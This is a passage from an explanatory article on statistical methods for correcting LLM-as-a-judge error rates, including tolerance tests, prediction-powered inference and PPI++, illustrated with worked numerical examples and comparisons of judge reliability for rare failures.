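Suppose the tolerance is 25% and people find 20 wrong answers in a sample of 100. The judge flags 18 of those 20 and 4 of the 80 correct answers, so c is 90% and f is 5%. The converted tolerance F is 26.3%, and with 10,000 judge scores the threshold is 22.1%. If the judge flags 19% of the large set, the system passes. It would fail the equivalent test on the 100 human labels alone, which requires a failure rate below 17.9%, because its failure rate in that sample is 20%.

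Feng and colleagues simulated the test with the same tolerance and numbers of labels. It kept wrongful certifications within the 5% limit even when the judge was poor. With a good judge, it certified acceptable systems more often than human labels alone did. When the judge had a catch rate of 95% but a false alarm rate of 50%, the test matched human labels alone or did worse. Experiments on toxicity classifiers and on the safety of a chatbot's responses gave similar results. In all these settings, a version given the judge's true rates did better than any practical method, so much of the practical methods' shortfall comes from having to estimate those rates.

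The 5% limit is approximate, because the theorem behind it allows an extra error that shrinks as the numbers of labels grow. In one of Feng and colleagues' own examples, with 25 labels, the test certified a classifier of hateful tweets that was wrong 41% of the time, against a tolerance of 30%. The judge flagged 9 of the 17 correct verdicts in the human-labelled sample, a false alarm rate of 53%, but it flagged only 45% of the large set. The correction formula would have put the failure rate at −17%, which is impossible and should have warned the team that its estimate of f was too high.

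The labels used to estimate the judge's rates also can't be the ones used to choose the judge. A team that tries several judges and keeps the one that does best on those labels will overestimate that judge's accuracy.

### Why the test fails for rare errors

A tolerance of 25% is far too high for severe errors. At a tolerance of 1%, a judge with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% would flag 5.75% of answers from a system exactly at the limit, and 5% from a system that made no errors. The test has to detect this 0.75 percentage point difference, but a false alarm rate estimated from 100 correct answers has a standard error of about 2.2 points, nearly three times as large.

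Under these conditions, the test would certify a flawless system only about one time in 20. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 5,200 human-labelled correct answers. If people instead read 299 accepted answers and found no severe errors, that would show a severe-error rate below 1%.

A separate problem is that the estimated catch rate can be too high. A random sample of 100 answers with a 1% failure rate contains about one wrong answer. If the judge flags it, the estimated catch rate is 100%, and the formula adds no safety margin for error in that estimate. Suppose the judge's real catch rate is 40% and it never raises false alarms. It would flag about 0.8% of the answers from a system with a 2% failure rate. That is just under the threshold of 0.84%, so the system would probably pass. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare,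 and suggest using exact bounds in future versions.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tries to get more from few labels. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's rates together, restricting the judge's rates to a plausible range based on the human labels. This makes the estimate less variable but adds some bias if the range is wrong. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. Applying it separately to answers grouped by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%. These gains are useful for common failures but far too small to replace the thousands of labels needed at a 1% tolerance.

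### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the judge's total without estimating its catch rate or false alarm rate. In prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample of the answers being tested, and the team measures how far the judge overcounts or undercounts failures in it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the basic formula:

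estimate = flagged rate in the large set − (flagged rate in the sample − true failure rate in the sample)

Suppose a judge flags 6% of 10,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 300 answers, people find four severe errors, while the judge flags three of those and 16 correct answers. The judge's count of 19 is 15 too high, which is 5% of the sample. Subtracting 5 percentage points from the original 6% gives an estimated severe error rate of 1%.

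A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's scores a weight, usually between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is uninformative, the weight is close to zero and the estimate is close to the one from human review alone. The table shows the result of each method on the same data. The standard errors are rough because the sample contains only four failures.

| Method | Estimated failure rate | Standard error |
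|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags, uncorrected | 6.0% | 0.2 points |
| Correction using the judge's rates | 0.9% | 1.9 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 1.0% | 1.4 |
| Weighted version (PPI++) | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Human labels alone | 1.3% | 0.66 |

The uncorrected figure looks the most precise but is the furthest from the human result. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, basic prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction using the judge's rates. In this example, though, both are much less precise than using the 300 human labels alone, and the weighted version is only slightly more precise.

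How much a judge adds depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. If people label n of N answers, the weighted version makes those labels worth:

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

For a given judge, ρ² falls as failures become rarer, because false alarms make up a larger share of its flags. The next table assumes a catch rate of 80%, a false alarm rate of 5%, and 300 human labels among 10,000 judge scores.

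| True failure rate | ρ² | Human labels that 300 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.56 | 660 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 444 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 333 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 303 |

The judge helps much less when errors are rare. If a fifth of answers are wrong, it more than doubles the value of the human labels, but if one in 1,000 is wrong, 10,000 judge scores help about as much as having a person read three more answers.

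### False findings despite high agreement

These corrections are needed even when the judge agrees well with people, though researchers often skip them in that case. Arawjo (2026) showed this in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* by simulating judges with various biases and testing for differences between groups that were in fact equal. For scores on a rating scale, false findings were most likely when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. A likely reason is that a judge with little random error scores consistently, so even a small bias towards one group looks statistically significant. For yes-or-no verdicts, better agreement reduced the risk, but an agreement of 0.81 (by Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance) still produced false findings about 37% of the time.

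A test on real essays had the same problem. Six language models scored 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Their average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human ratings, conventionally called "substantial agreement". A standard test on the models' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained raters' scores for the same essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had mainly overrated essays on one topic. After correction with 30 human-rated essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples, 5% of them showed a false difference, which is the rate expected of a sound test.

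Bias can also hide an improvement. In a simulated example, a new prompt made answers better but shorter, and the judge favoured longer answers. The judge's uncorrected scores showed no difference, but the corrected scores usually showed the improvement. A team comparing pipeline versions faces this risk whenever an update changes the style of the answers.

Arawjo's free software package, evalstats, applies prediction-powered inference to common statistical tests. It does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels per group, and Arawjo advises collecting at least 30. People should label a random selection of answers without knowing which version wrote each one, and the team should adjust the judge's instructions using only other data. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. By these thresholds, the judge in the table above is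 worth using at failure rates above about 7% but not below about 2%.

The minimum of 15 labels is meant for comparing average scores and is much too low for rare errors. If 1% of answers are severely wrong, a random sample of 15 contains no severe errors 86% of the time, and a sample of 30 contains none 74% of the time. When the sample contains none, a judge that misses most errors but raises no false alarms would agree with people on every labelled answer, so the correction would leave its count unchanged. Arawjo notes that evalstats doesn't yet guard against this. As a stopgap, he suggests adding two invented disagreements to the labelled data for each group, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

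### What the methods assume

Prediction-powered inference requires the human-labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers being tested. Suppose a team instead uses an old labelled set in which half the answers are wrong. A judge with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% undercounts failures in that set by 7.5 percentage points. If the judge flags 6% of the new answers, the method adds 7.5 points and estimates a failure rate of 13.5%, when the true rate is 1.3%.

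The correction using the judge's rates would give the right answer in this case, because it doesn't require the old and new sets to have the same share of errors. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But it requires the judge to recognise errors equally well in both sets. If the judge catches 80% of the old errors but only 40% of those that got past the checker, the same 6% flagged rate means 2.9% of answers are wrong, not 1.3%. Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem if the labels come from a fresh random sample. A fresh sample is usually safer for a review pipeline, because the checker changes which errors remain.

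Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so if reviewers miss half of the severe errors, the corrected estimate will also miss about half.

### When to read the answers instead

Lee and colleagues also calculated when the correction using the judge's rates is more precise than using the same human labels to count failures directly. For a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, their formula requires an accuracy of at least 85% when half of the answers are wrong and 99% when 1% are wrong, even with unlimited judge scores. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

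It is therefore usually better for people to count severe errors directly. A direct count also allows an exact upper bound on the failure rate, even when the test finds no failures. A judge is worth using when failures are common, or when it raises almost no false alarms and the team has measured its catch rate on accepted answers. Arawjo advises labelling everything by hand if the set is small enough, or if people don't agree well on the labels.

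A judge can still help people find errors to fix. Suppose 133 of 10,000 accepted answers are severely wrong and a judge flags 600 answers, including 107 of the wrong ones. People could read all 600 and a random 300 of the rest. If they find no errors among those 300, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is about 2.0%. Reading 900 randomly chosen answers would give a similar bound but uncover only about 12 of the errors.
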